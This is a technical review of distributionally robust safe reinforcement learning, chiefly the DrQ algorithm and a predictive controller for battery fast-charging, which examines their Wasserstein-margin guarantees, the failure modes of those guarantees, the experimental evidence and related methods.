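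DrQ has no such penalty. For any fixed q, the correct H for the tightened costs satisfies the Bellman equation exactly, so the objective does not favour a wrong H. Korkmaz's result concerns disturbances of the observed state, not safety constraints or Wasserstein margins, so it is not evidence that DrQ's margin distorts H. It does show that a designer who added this kind of robust training to DrQ could no longer assume that a better training score means more accurate values.

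### Prediction errors instead of TD errors

Kandel and Moura's predictive controller avoids several of these problems because its residuals are differences between observed and predicted voltages. For a prediction two steps ahead, it simulates both steps with the model, starting from the earlier state, and compares the final predicted voltage with the observed one. It repeats these comparisons for all past data whenever it updates the model.

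The difference is clearest when errors have the same sign. Suppose a model underestimates the rise in voltage by 0.01 V at every step. After eight steps, its prediction is 0.08 V too low, and the eight-step residuals include the full error. If an undiscounted H were too low by the same amount at every step, its TD errors would be zero.

The residual and the margin are also in the same units. A residual of 0.08 V means the voltage was 0.08 V higher than predicted, and a margin of 0.08 V on the voltage limit corrects for exactly that error. The margin also does not enter the residuals, because neither the observed voltage nor the model's prediction depends on where the designer sets the working limit. It can still influence the residuals indirectly by changing which currents the controller chooses and therefore which data it collects.

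In exchange for these advantages, the method considers only the near future. In the battery test, the controller looks at most eight seconds ahead, while H in principle covers all later steps. Kandel and Moura also tested the controller on a simulated car that had to avoid obstacles, with a horizon of 12 steps of 0.2 seconds, or 2.4 seconds. The car can slow down by at most 1 metre per second each second, so from a speed of 5 metres per second it needs five seconds and 12.5 metres to stop. It can also steer, but some obstacles may come within the horizon too late for the car to steer around them or stop. An accurate error distribution for the next 2.4 seconds does not protect the car in this situation, which Kandel and Moura exclude by assuming that a safe path always exists.

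The car study also kept only the one-step residuals and applied them at all 12 depths. This assumes that the error does not depend on how far ahead the model predicts, which the study found reasonable in its experiments. But it gives up the main advantage of residuals over TD errors, because one-step residuals do not show how errors of the same sign build up.

DrQ could measure its value error more directly without a model of the battery. In a deterministic system, the total cost the agent observes after an action is at least the total it would have incurred by acting as safely as possible from then on. The observed total minus H is therefore at least as large as the value error. At γ = 0.5, costs more than ten steps ahead have a weight of less than 0.1%, so the agent would wait only about 25 seconds for each residual. The resulting margin would be too wide whenever the agent had explored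 carelessly after the action, and would still cover only the actions the agent had tried.

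## The distribution that the guarantee is about

The certificate's fourth premise is that the error at the moment of action comes from the same distribution as the recorded errors. It can fail even if the residuals are independent and measure the value error exactly. DrQ's list pools residuals from every state and action in the agent's past. But the battery is now in one particular state, where errors may be larger or smaller than usual. The agent also takes the action that Q ranks highest among those H rates as safe, so the errors in H influence which action it takes.

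### Averages over states

Kandel and Moura use one margin for all states and actions, and they call this conservative. That is true in states where H is more accurate than usual. Where H is less accurate, the same margin may be too small, because the chance constraint limits only an average:

Σ p(s) · P(R > q in state s) ≤ η,

where p(s) is the share of recorded steps in state s. Suppose the agent has visited 50 states equally often, and that errors always exceed the margin in one of them and never in the other 49. The average is 2%, which meets the limit. If a later policy spends half its time in the bad state, errors exceed the margin in half of all steps, although H and the battery are the same as before.

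If the new policy visits each state at most C times as often as the recorded data do, the probability that an error exceeds the margin is at most C · η. In the example, C is 25, so the bound is 50%.

Large ratios are likely early in training. The agent chooses currents roughly at random in the first episode, so if there are 47 of them, each accounts for about 2% of the data. From the second episode on, it takes the current with the highest Q at least 80% of the time. Since its reward depends on charging quickly, this will often be the highest current that H permits. The agent's most frequent choice may therefore be almost 40 times as common as in the data behind the margin. The mismatch shrinks as later episodes add steps chosen by highest Q to the data.

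If D is correct, a margin that still equals D is conservative in every state. The purpose of collecting data is to bring the margin below D, and once it is below D, it matters whether the guarantee holds in each state or only on average.

Robust reinforcement learning usually avoids averaging over states. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a standard formulation that places a separate Wasserstein ambiguity set around the estimated next-state distribution of every state-action pair. The agent plans for the worst distribution in each set, so the protection holds in each state if every set contains the true distribution for its pair. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) develops a training method for such sets over a fixed number of steps.

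Setting a separate DrQ margin for each current in each state would take a lot of data. With 47 currents and 1,000 states, the 47,000 margins would need 919 million residuals at the main study's settings before they could all fall below D. Collecting that many would take about 73 years of charging.

### Selecting misjudged actions

Even a correct 2% limit for every state and action would not limit the risk of a decision to 2%. Suppose that the battery is in a state where currents up to 30 A are safe. H has a 2% chance of wrongly accepting each of the ten currents from 31 to 40 A, independently of the others, and always rejects higher ones. The chance that at least one unsafe current passes is

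1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

A higher current charges the battery faster, so the unsafe current may well have a higher Q-value than all the safe ones, in which case the agent chooses it.

Random exploration is far safer here. An agent that picks at random among the accepted currents has 31 safe ones to choose from and, on average, 0.2 unsafe ones, so it picks an unsafe one about 0.6% of the time. DrQ explores 20% of the time, so its overall risk in this example is about 15%.

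*Don't Look Back in Anger* (Keehan, Anderson and Wiesemann, 2025) mentions a related problem, the "optimizer's curse", in which a decision that looks best on limited data tends to perform worse than expected. Ambiguity sets reduce this problem when the uncertain quantity has the same distribution whatever the decision, because the worst-case bound then holds for every decision at once. For example, a shop's customers want the same amount of a product however much the shop has ordered. In DrQ, each action has its own error, so the agent also chooses an error when it chooses an action. A bound on the pooled errors therefore does not apply to the highest-ranked action.

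The 18% risk is calculated for independent errors, which is pessimistic for a battery because H is smooth, so its errors at neighbouring currents will tend to occur together. If errors occurred at all ten currents together or at none, the risk would be 2%. Whatever the dependence, the risk cannot exceed 10 × 2% = 20%. A designer who knows nothing about the dependence would need a limit of 0.2% per action to guarantee at most 2% per decision. That would raise the required number of residuals from 19,560 to about 2 million.

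The battery allows a less demanding solution because its voltage always rises with the current. The agent could accept a current only if H also accepts every smaller one. An unsafe current would then pass only if 31 A did, and the risk would be 2% again. DrQ has no such rule, and in many problems actions can't be ordered from safe to dangerous in this way.

Experience corrects some of these mistakes. When the agent takes an action that H wrongly accepts, it records the violation, and the next fit should raise H for that action. The agent does not try actions that H wrongly rejects, so errors of excessive caution can remain. DrQ computes its residuals only after the fit, so the list may also understate the error of the next misjudged action.

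### Environments that change

So far the battery has stayed the same, but real cells age, and their resistance rises in the cold. Kandel and Moura say that DrQ can't handle an environment whose dynamics change. Old steps would no longer describe the battery, so the residuals would grow, and q with them. They suggest that a scheme for forgetting old data might help, but leave this to future work.

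A growing margin would protect the battery, but it would come late. Suppose the agent has 3,500 stored steps with residuals of zero when the internal resistance rises from 0.010 to 0.012 ohm. At 30 A, this raises the voltage by 0.06 V. If the margin came from the empirical distribution alone, it would stay at zero until the new errors made up more than 2% of the stored residuals, which would take 72 steps, or three minutes of charging. The delay grows with the amount of data stored before the resistance changed. With 350,000 stored steps, it would be 7,143 steps, or about 51 charging runs.

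### Two bounds on the effect of a shift

Let δ be the Wasserstein distance between the distribution that produced the residuals and the distribution of the errors the agent faces now. These distributions may differ because of the battery, a new policy or the selection of actions.

By the triangle inequality, the distance from the empirical distribution to the present one is at most the sampling error plus δ. The ambiguity set is therefore certain to contain the present distribution if

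radius ≥ sampling error + δ.

A smaller radius cannot protect against every shift of size δ, because the total distance can equal the sum of the two distances. This happens, for example, if the recorded errors are too low by chance and the shift raises all errors. Keehan and colleagues prove a similar bound on the expected distance for data with unequal weights, and note that its shift term is essentially as small as possible. At η = 0.02, each millivolt of shift adds 0.05 V to the margin.

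More data reduces only the sampling error. Keehan and colleagues give an example in which every past observation has the same value and the next distribution is a distance δ away. A set with a radius below δ does not contain that distribution, however many observations there are.

*Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) uses a single radius to cover both sampling error and moderate shifts, provided the new distribution lies inside the set. DrQ's formula allows only for sampling error. If the actual sampling error is smaller than the formula allows for, the rest of the radius can cover some shift, but the designer does not know how much.

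The other bound applies to a margin that the designer has already set. For any positive s,

P(R > q + s, now) ≤ P(R > q, before) + δ/s.

To see why, suppose that the probability on the left exceeds the first probability on the right by x. Then at every threshold between q and q + s, the probability of a larger error has risen by at least x, so the area between the two distribution curves is at least x · s. For a single error, this area equals the Wasserstein distance δ, so x is at most δ/s.

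With δ = 0.001 V and s = 0.05 V, the shift adds at most δ/s, or two percentage points. If errors exceeded the margin 2% of the time before the shift, they now exceed a margin widened by 0.05 V at most 4% of the time. Adding δ to the radius widens the margin by the same 0.05 V and keeps the limit at 2%, but only if the margin comes from the worst-case calculation. The δ/s bound applies however the margin was chosen.

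The extra distance s is essential. If every error is 0.029 V and the margin is 0.03 V, a shift of 0.002 V raises the failure rate from zero to 100%.

Neither bound helps much when a policy moves into a bad state. Suppose errors are 0.1 V in the one bad state out of 50 and zero elsewhere. When the policy's share of time in the bad state rises from 2% to 50%, 48% of the probability moves by 0.1 V, so δ is 0.048 V. Adding this to the radius would add 2.4 V to the margin, so the margin would be D.

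### Forgetting at the right speed

Keehan and colleagues provide a more systematic way to discount old data. They assume that the designer knows a limit on how far the distribution can drift, for example at most ρ from one observation to the next. Including older observations reduces the sampling error but brings in data from more outdated distributions, so these observations get less weight. For a steady drift and the ordinary Wasserstein distance, the best weights decrease linearly with age until they reach zero.

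The radius cannot shrink to zero under such a drift. Over a middle range of drift speeds, the bound on the radius is proportional to the cube root of the speed ρ, so it doubles when the drift is eight times as fast.

A simpler version with equal weights shows what this would mean for DrQ. If the agent keeps only the n most recent residuals, their average age is about n/2 steps, and the required radius is about

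D · √( 2 ln(1/(1 − β)) / n ) + ρn/2.

At the main study's settings, the radius must be below 0.004 V for the margin to fall below D, even if all residuals are zero. A radius that small requires the drift to be slower than about 0.00000006 V per step and the agent to keep about 44,000 residuals. Over the 314 charging runs that produce these residuals, the error distribution must move by less than 0.003 V in total. If the distribution can drift faster, the margin stays at D however long the agent collects data. Linearly declining weights would make the radius only about 4% smaller.

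The theorem also assumes a known support and independent observations. In their experiments on a seller facing changing demand, Keehan and colleagues choose the radius and the drift limit based on how well past decisions would have performed, so the experiments don't test a certified radius. When demand changed only slightly, weighting all past observations equally and using no ambiguity set worked best.

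A drift limit is even harder to justify for a learning agent, because DrQ refits H after each episode. A refit can change the errors abruptly even if the battery has not changed.

*Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets* (2026) applies the drift model to whole price paths when training neural networks to offset financial risks. Its assumption is stricter because it limits how far each path may move between periods, not just the average movement. If 1% of errors jump from zero to 0.1 V, the average displacement is 0.001 V, but the jump would exceed any individual limit below 0.1 V.

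### Using known dynamics

A designer who knows the equations behind the change can calculate its effect on the ambiguity set. Boskos and colleagues do this for linear systems whose equations may vary over time in a known way. They start from a set for the state at one time and update its radius at each step:

new radius = a · old radius + w.

Here a is the largest factor by which one step can stretch the difference between two states, and w is an upper bound on the typical size of the random disturbance. If the designer knows the distribution of the disturbance, w drops out.

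Whether the set remains useful depends on the factor a. The capacitor voltage in DrQ's battery keeps 90% of its value at each step, so a is 0.9. With w = 0.0001 V, a radius of 0.001 V then stays constant. Over 140 steps, it would grow to 0.015 V if a were 1, and to more than 1,200 V if a were 1.1.

Boskos and colleagues test their ambiguity sets on a power network with discharging batteries, whose currents they treat as fixed and known in advance. The sets don't cover DrQ's case, where the agent chooses its current in response to the state, without access to the equations. They also don't cover a cell whose resistance changes in an unknown way.

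*Dynamics of Data-Driven Ambiguity Sets for Hyperbolic Conservation Laws with Uncertain Inputs* (Boso, Boskos and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to quantities that vary in space as well as time, such as the density of traffic along a highway. The designer has to know the equation governing the quantity and its parameters. The solution must also be smooth, which for traffic means conditions far from congestion.

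A controller can also try to keep the shift small instead of enlarging the set. *Distributionally Robust Planning with $\mathcal{L}_1$ Adaptive Control* (Hakobyan, Nazarians and colleagues, 2026) combines a planner with a fast adaptive controller. The controller repeatedly compares the robot's measured motion with a prediction, estimates the unknown forces from the difference, and counteracts them. The distribution of the robot's true state then provably stays within a known Wasserstein distance of the model's distribution, and this bound requires no samples from the true distribution. The planner adds a separate, sample-based radius for the uncertain positions of obstacles.

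This requires a known linear model and limits on how abruptly the unknown forces can vary. The guarantee covers each planning step separately, and only as long as the planner finds a solution.

Hakobyan and colleagues simulated a robot that followed four different paths among moving obstacles, with 100 runs per path. Without the adaptive controller, between 8% and 86% of runs failed, depending on the path. With the controller, 1% failed on one path and none on the other three. But they had tuned the radii for performance, starting from the certified values, so the low failure rates are evidence for the controller rather than for the certificate.

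Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, let the radius depend on how uncertain the agent is. Their example is a drone crossing a canyon in unknown wind. The drone has a list of possible wind conditions and a model of how it would move in each, and it updates the conditions' probabilities as it flies. The radius is a constant k times the entropy of these probabilities, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one condition has probability 1. With two possible conditions, the entropy is 0.69 at even odds and 0.20 when one condition has a probability of 95%, so the radius shrinks by about 70%.

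In this model, the wind condition is drawn once and then stays fixed, so only the drone's belief changes. If the wind changed after the drone had become confident, the radius would be smallest when the drone most needed a large one. If the drone gives the true condition a probability of only 1%, the paper's rule for choosing k makes the radius at most about 8% of the largest possible distance, while the true distribution may be 99% of that distance away. Such a mistaken belief is rare if the wind is fixed and the drone's list and starting probabilities are correct.

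In the paper's main worked example, an agent can sprint or crawl across a bridge. It starts to sprint when its confidence that the bridge is safe reaches 98.3%. This threshold is the same for every k because the terms that contain the radius cancel out. The paper's other tests are also small computed examples, and its guarantees concern expected reward, not the probability of breaking a limit.

### Margins that depend on the state

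Kandel and Moura propose a state-dependent margin, in which a second function predicts the TD error. The proposal is untested, but it would directly address the problem of averaging. A simple alternative is to divide the states and currents into regions and calculate a margin for each.

With 100 regions, the agent would need about 2 million residuals before every margin could fall below D, even if its visits were spread evenly. To have 98% confidence that all 100 margins are valid, it would need about 4.3 million, or four months of continuous charging.

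The agent would also visit regions unevenly. A region with few residuals has a margin of D, which keeps the agent away from currents near the real limit. The agent therefore collects the least data in the regions where a smaller margin would let it charge faster.

The designer can use residuals from neighbouring regions by treating the difference between them as a shift. Suppose errors change by at most 0.0001 V per ampere of current. Residuals from currents up to 5 A away then differ by at most 0.0005 V, and using them adds at most 0.025 V to the margin. The designer then needs to know a limit on how fast errors change between states, instead of a limit on how fast they change over time.

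A second function of the kind that Kandel and Moura propose would learn such patterns from the data. In the bad state, where the error is 0.1 V, it might predict 0.08 V of that error and leave 0.02 V. The Wasserstein calculation would pool the remaining errors over all states, so the guarantee would still be an average. But a change of policy would do less harm. If the policy's time in the bad state rose from 2% to 50%, δ would be about 0.01 V instead of 0.048 V.

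The function would have to be accurate in the states the agent visits next, including those it has rarely seen. It would also need residuals from steps withheld from the fit. If the agent set aside half of each 140-step episode, only 70 new steps per episode would remain for fitting H.

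## What the experiments measured

Kandel and Moura tested DrQ on two simulated batteries and tested their predictive controller on a simulated battery and a simulated car.

### DrQ on the main battery model

The main study trained DrQ and an ordinary deep Q-network (DQN), each in ten independent runs of 25 episodes. The DQN has no constraint function or margin. It gets the same reward as DrQ, minus 1 for every step above 3.6 V.

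Kandel and Moura left out the first episode of each run, in which DrQ has no protection. In the remaining 240 exploratory episodes, the voltage exceeded its limit in three (1.25%). These violations took up about eight of the 33,600 steps (0.023%), while the 2% limit on violations would have allowed 672. With the DQN, the voltage exceeded its limit throughout training, more often and by larger amounts than with DrQ.

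However, the DQN is a weak baseline. Six of its ten runs ended with a policy that applied no current, which is safe but useless, so Kandel and Moura's description of its final policy as consistently unsafe can apply to at most four runs.

Three violating episodes out of 240 are weak evidence that the rate per episode is below 2%, the limit Kandel and Moura compare it with. If each episode independently had a 2% chance of a violation, three or fewer of the 240 would have one about 29% of the time. At 95% confidence, the result is compatible with any rate up to 3.2%.

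Even this overstates the precision, because episodes in the same run share networks and stored data. If all three violating episodes came from one run, it would be better to count one run with a violation out of ten, and the true share of such runs could be as high as 39%.

The step count is much stronger evidence that DrQ met its limit, because the limit applies to single steps. But a rate 87 times below the limit doesn't confirm the calculation behind the margin. If done in volts, that calculation would have kept the margin at its full assumed width throughout.

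### The electrochemical model

The second study uses a more detailed model, which tracks the temperature and the lithium concentrations inside the cell. The two constraints that mattered in practice were a lower limit on the lithium concentration in the electrolyte at the anode and an upper limit on the temperature. Kandel and Moura set η to 5% and again ran DrQ and a DQN ten times for 25 episodes.

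DrQ performed 31% better than the DQN on average, and it broke the concentration limit less often and by smaller amounts. The comparison favoured the DQN, because Kandel and Moura had given it a fail-safe that cut the current to zero when the concentration got too low. Without the fail-safe, the DQN tended to use the maximum current in early episodes and crashed the simulation.

By contrast, DrQ violated the temperature limit more often than the DQN did. Kandel and Moura explain that the cell only gets hot after sustained high current, and that DrQ had learned to charge aggressively while the DQN often had not. A baseline can therefore look safe on one constraint because it performs its task badly.

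DrQ violated at least one constraint in 4.82% of steps across all episodes and runs. Kandel and Moura take this as validation of the 5% limit, but a margin built for the worst case should normally keep violations well below the limit, as one did in the power-grid simulations by Duan and colleagues.

One possible explanation is that the 4.82% includes the unprotected first episodes. These make up 3,500 of the 87,500 steps, or 4%. If every one of those steps was a violation, the rate in the protected episodes was only about 0.85%. If none of them was, the protected rate was 5.02%, slightly above the limit. (Each constraint had its own 5% allowance, so a combined rate of 5.02% would not necessarily break either one.)

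If most of the violations occurred in protected episodes, several of the failed premises could be responsible. The TD errors may have understated the value errors, or the assumed support of 1 may have been too narrow. The agent may have reached states where H was positive for every current, which the certificate does not cover. An overall rate doesn't show which of these causes was responsible, and it could be close to 5% by coincidence.

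### Learning to charge in a single run

The predictive controller gives a cleaner comparison, because Kandel and Moura ran the same controller with and without its margin. Each of the ten runs lasted 500 steps of one second, and the violation limit was 2.5% per step. On average, the voltage was too high in 0.68% of steps with the margin and 12.22% without it.

| Run | Steps above 3.6 V, with margin | Steps above 3.6 V, without | Highest voltage, with margin | Highest voltage, without |
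|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 11.0% | 3.686 V | 3.644 V |
| 2 | 4.0% | 27.8% | 3.769 V | 3.768 V |
| 4 | 1.8% | 20.6% | 3.603 V | 3.671 V |
| 8 | 0.2% | 10.6% | 3.749 V | 3.629 V |
| Average of all ten | 0.68% | 12.22% | 3.648 V | 3.691 V |

The controller with the margin had fewer violations in all ten runs. If the margin made no difference, this would happen by chance only once in 1,024 experiments. The result is therefore good evidence that a margin reduces violations, even with only ten runs.

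The evidence on the size of the violations is more mixed. The margin lowered the peak voltage by 0.043 V on average, but raised it in runs 1, 2 and 8. Run 8 had only one violating step, which was 0.15 V above the limit. A chance constraint allows this because it limits only the probability of a violation.

The violations were also spread unevenly across runs, which the average obscures. Three runs had none, five had one each, and run 2 had 20 of the 34 violating steps. Run 2's rate of 4.0% is above the 2.5% limit, but that alone doesn't refute the certificate. If violations were independent and occurred in exactly 2.5% of steps, a run would have 20 or more about 3% of the time, and a set of ten runs would include at least one such run about a quarter of the time.

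The certificate also allows some margins to be inadequate, but how many is unclear because Kandel and Moura give the confidence β as 0.99 in a table and 0.95 in the text. If each run used a single margin, the chance of at least one inadequate margin in ten runs would be at most about 10% with β = 0.99 and 40% with β = 0.95. The controller recalculates its margin at every step, so the guarantee for a run is weaker than either figure implies.

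In the nine runs where the battery reached its target without the margin, adding the margin increased the average charging time by about 6.5%, from 6.90 to 7.35 minutes. In the remaining run, the battery failed to reach its target without the margin.

### Driving among obstacles

In the driving test, the controller had to cross a 100-by-100-metre area while learning how its car responded to steering and acceleration. Kandel and Moura deliberately gave it an objective that pushed the car towards obstacles. They allowed violations in 0.5% of steps.

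With the margin, the car entered an obstacle in one of 1,604 steps, by less than 4 centimetres. Without it, the car entered obstacles in 97 of 1,868 steps, at least once in every run, and by as much as 2.6 metres, more than five times the car's length.

With the margin, violations occurred in one of 1,604 steps, about an eighth of the 0.5% limit. If steps were independent and the true rate was 0.5%, the chance of seeing at most one violation would be about 0.3%. Violations cluster, because a car that enters an obstacle needs time to get out, but nine of the ten runs with the margin had none. All runs began from the same position, speed and direction, and apparently used the same map, so the test shows little about how the controller would perform on other maps.

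### Larger errors in use than in testing

The same research group also measured how much the errors changed between testing and use. In *Distributionally Robust Surrogate Optimal Control for High-Dimensional Systems*, Kandel, Park and Moura (2021) trained a predictive model on data from 150 random charging simulations at 8°C. They held out a fifth of the data for testing and calculated the margin from the model's errors on it, so fitting had not reduced those errors.

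The safety limit applies to the side-reaction overpotential, a voltage inside the cell. If this voltage becomes negative, lithium metal starts to form on the anode, which damages the cell. Kandel and colleagues accepted a 10% risk of violating the limit and obtained a margin of 0.020 V.

The controller with this margin charged the battery in 34.1 minutes without violating the voltage limit. The controller without it took 32.35 minutes and violated the limit in 25.38% of steps, by up to 0.0082 V. An aggressive version of a standard industry protocol took 30.6 minutes but violated the limit by up to 0.12 V.

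Kandel and colleagues compared the model's predictions with what happened during charging. The largest error was 0.5033 V, which is 2.9 times the largest error in the test set and 25 times the margin. The overpotential still stayed above its limit of zero. The margin was too small to cover every error, so the large ones must have been in the harmless direction or have occurred when the overpotential was well above the limit.

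Kandel and colleagues present this as an example of how Wasserstein sets protect against unfamiliar data, but they do not check whether the shift fell within their ambiguity set. They also appear to have tested only one charging run per controller. The measurement is more informative about the fourth premise, because the run was safe even though the errors in use clearly did not have the same distribution as the recorded ones.

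### What the comparisons leave open

In most of these simulations, agents with a margin had fewer and smaller violations than agents without one. It is less clear how much the Wasserstein calculation contributed.

DrQ uses different networks from the DQN, has a separate constraint function, and rejects actions that this function classifies as unsafe. An agent with all of these features and a margin of zero might also have been much safer than the DQN, but Kandel and Moura did not test one. The predictive controller's comparison isolates the margin, but it doesn't show whether the margin has to come from an ambiguity set. A hand-picked constant margin of the same average size might give the same result.

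These studies also don't report coverage, which an experimenter could measure only by repeating the whole procedure many times, and they don't change one assumption while keeping the others fixed. A low violation rate could mean that the assumptions were nearly true, that the margin was wide enough to make up for false ones, or that the agent rarely came close to its limit.

### Other tests of safety limits

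Some work on other methods comes closer to separating these causes. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that updates a policy while trying to keep every intermediate policy safe. Before each update, the method estimates the policy's values from a batch of episodes. With ten episodes per estimate, less than 0.4% of the policies were unsafe, and with 400 none were. However, the study classifies a policy as safe or unsafe using an estimate of its constraint value, so estimation errors also affect the reported safety.

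*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the guarantee of a closely related method from unbiased to biased estimates. With high probability, the size of the violation is at most the bias plus a sampling error. The sampling error shrinks to zero as the number of episodes grows, but the bias remains. The theorem doesn't apply to DrQ, but collecting more TD errors likewise won't make DrQ's margin adequate if they are systematically smaller than its value errors.

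*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests whether several algorithms keep a safety cost below a stated threshold. Only the paper's own method, PLS, met the main threshold in every task. PLS starts with a policy trained on existing data and then tries different target returns. Its safety theorem also covers this exploration, but the paper reports that staying safe after the first deployment was sometimes difficult in practice. The final policy may therefore meet the threshold even if violations occurred earlier.

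*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability that a policy violates its constraints. It classifies whole trajectories as safe or unsafe, which allows constraints such as a limit on a vehicle's average speed. A wide gap between the bounds means that the policy needs more testing. The bounds assume that training trajectories are representative of those in deployment. The battery measurements by Kandel and colleagues show how badly a similar assumption can fail, though Prashant and Easwaran call theirs trivial.

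### An audit of learned risk estimates

*When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026) gives the most direct test of whether an agent's risk estimates are accurate, by comparing them with actual outcomes. It tested a different kind of algorithm, distributional reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns a probability distribution of future reward for each action instead of just an average. A cautious agent can use this distribution to avoid actions with a small chance of a very bad result.

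The experiments used 33 agents trained with three common algorithms (QR-DQN, C51 and IQN) on simplified versions of the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix. In each state tested, the game was saved and restarted thousands of times to find the true distribution of rewards after each of the agent's two highest-rated actions. The analysis then focused on cases where the agent predicted a trade-off, meaning that each action was better than the other at some level of risk. The size of the trade-off was measured with a quantity derived from the Wasserstein distance.

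Between 40% and 95% of the strongest predicted trade-offs were false at 95% confidence, depending on the algorithm and the game. For C51 and IQN, Prasad tested 882 states and could not confirm any predicted trade-off. In some Breakout states, the ball was already lost and all 2,000 simulated futures gave the same reward, but the agent predicted widely spread results.

An audit could fail to confirm any trade-offs because it is too insensitive, so Prasad also trained agents in a small test environment with real trade-offs of known size. The audit confirmed 96% to 100% of these trade-offs, including faint ones.

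Following the agents' risk estimates worked much better in some games than in others. In the Breakout states where QR-DQN predicted the largest trade-offs, it identified the safer action 81% of the time, compared with 44% for a rule based only on average reward. In Seaquest it did so 34% of the time, compared with 63% for the average-reward rule. Prasad found no general way to tell in advance whether an agent's estimates would help.

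The agents' predictions did not become more accurate as their play improved. Between 500,000 and 3 million training steps, the QR-DQN agents' score in Breakout rose from 8.6 to 14.4, while the share of false predictions stayed above 80%. Averaging five networks helped somewhat, but training the agents to avoid risk did not. Rescaling produced fewer false predictions only because it shrank the predictions until the agent no longer predicted any real trade-off.

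Prasad attributes the false predictions to training, particularly to learning from targets that contain the agent's own estimates while its policy keeps changing. DrQ's constraint function is trained in the same way, but DrQ does not learn a distribution of future costs, so the audit's error rates don't apply to it. The audit does show that risk estimates can be inaccurate at the decisions that depend on them even when the score and average fit are good, and it provides a method for checking those estimates.

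### An experiment that would separate the premises

DrQ's main battery model suits such a check because an experimenter can calculate the true value that H is supposed to estimate. After any action, stopping charging is safest because it gives the lowest possible voltage at every later step. The true value is therefore the cost of the present step plus the discounted costs of later steps at zero current, and the value error is that value minus H. The model is deterministic, so one simulation per state and current is enough.

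The original settings would not test the theorem well, because even after 3,500 residuals the margin would depend only on the assumed support. With η = 20% and β = 0.9, the margin can start to fall after about 115 residuals. If all residuals were zero, it would fall to 18% of D after 3,500. These values are too risky for a real battery but suitable for testing the theorem in a simulation.

The reference condition should satisfy all the assumptions. The experimenter trains H, stops updating it, and simulates 3,500 separate charging runs with one fixed policy. From each run, they take the value error at one randomly chosen step. They use the true width of the error distribution and calculate the margin once, in volts. Each of the other conditions changes one part of this setup.

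| Condition | Change from the reference | Premise tested |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow support | D is half its true value | Known support |
| Consecutive steps | All 140 steps of 25 runs, instead of one step from each of 3,500 | Independent samples |
| TD errors | TD errors replace value errors at the same steps | The residuals are the relevant error |
| New policy | The agent picks the current with the highest Q after the margin is set | Same distribution in use |
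| Repeated calculation | A new margin after every 140 residuals, all of which must be adequate | Confidence over the whole of training |

The linearity premise needs no separate condition because DrQ meets it. A final group would run the complete DrQ algorithm with all of these changes except the narrow support, and would also count actual voltage violations.

In every condition, a margin is adequate if at most 20% of new value errors exceed it. The experimenter should also measure coverage, by checking whether the Wasserstein distance between the recorded and true error distributions is within the radius. A million new errors can approximate the true distribution with an expected inaccuracy of at most 0.0005 D, which is small compared with the radius of 0.036 D for 3,500 residuals. Measuring both adequacy and coverage would show how often a margin is adequate even though the ambiguity set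 does not contain the true distribution.

Each condition needs many repetitions with newly trained networks, because steps or episodes from the same run aren't independent. In 100 repetitions, 16 or more failures would occur only 4% of the time if exactly 10% of margins were inadequate, as the certificate allows, but about 87% of the time if the true share were 20%. DrQ took 5.57 seconds per episode on Kandel and Moura's desktop computer, so 100 runs of 25 episodes would take less than four hours.

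The radius formula is conservative, so small departures from an assumption may have no visible effect. The experimenter should therefore depart from each assumption in several steps, for example by setting D to 90%, 50% and 25% of its true value. This would show how far each assumption can fail before too many margins become inadequate.

Three more groups of agents would show whether the Wasserstein calculation itself is useful. The first would use DrQ with a margin of zero, and the second would use a constant margin equal to the average margin in the complete DrQ group. Each agent in the third group would use the margins that a different DrQ agent had calculated, episode by episode. If the third group were as safe as the original agents and charged as quickly, using an agent's own residuals would have no benefit, and a designer could set the margins for each episode before training.

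## Margins with a radius chosen by the designer

DrQ calculates its radius from the number of residuals, the confidence level and the assumed support. In many other methods, the designer picks the radius, and the method guarantees good behaviour in every environment within that distance of the data or the model.

In the earlier example of 100 battery residuals that are all zero, a designer who picks a radius of 0.002 V gets a margin of 0.1 V. This margin limits violations to 2% for every error distribution within 0.002 V of the recorded one. The guarantee holds for any number of residuals, whether or not they are independent. It has no confidence level because it doesn't depend on how the data were generated.

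But the method does not show that the battery's real errors are within 0.002 V. The finite-sample theorem gives a reason to believe they are if its premises are true. When a designer picks the radius, it is only a setting to tune unless there is some other reason to believe the bound, such as measurements of how much cells of the same type differ.

### Worst-case next states

In *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023) train agents to stay safe in environments that differ from the training environment. Each agent maximises its worst-case reward while keeping its worst-case expected total cost within a budget B.

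Each state s and action a has its own set of possible next-state distributions. Let ŝ′ be the next state in the training environment and s′ the next state in an altered one. The set contains every distribution of s′ for which

min over transport plans of E[ d(ŝ′, s′) ] ≤ ε,

where d is the cost of moving probability from ŝ′ to s′. If d is an ordinary distance, this is a Wasserstein ambiguity set. Queeney and colleagues also allow other cost functions, and in their experiments they use the squared relative change of a step, averaged over the n coordinates of the state:

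d = (1/n) · Σ ( (s′ᵢ − sᵢ)/(ŝ′ᵢ − sᵢ) − 1 )².

If the battery's charge rises by 1 percentage point in the training environment and by 1.02 points in the altered one, the relative change is 2%, and the squared change is 0.0004.

This cost function excludes some disturbances however large the radius is. If a coordinate does not change during a training step, there is no change to scale up, so it can't change in the altered step either. The set therefore doesn't include a gust of wind that moves a stationary robot.

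The method also assumes that the cost of the present step stays the same. In DrQ's main battery model, a rise in internal resistance increases the terminal voltage but leads to the same next state, because the state contains only the charge and the capacitor voltage. Training with this method would not protect an agent against the change unless the designer added the terminal voltage to the state.

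### From distributions to perturbations

To estimate its worst-case cost, the agent has to find the most dangerous distribution in each set. A theorem by Queeney and colleagues replaces this with a search for a function g that moves each next state to a more dangerous one:

worst-case cost = c(s,a) + γ · E[ V(g(ŝ′)) ].

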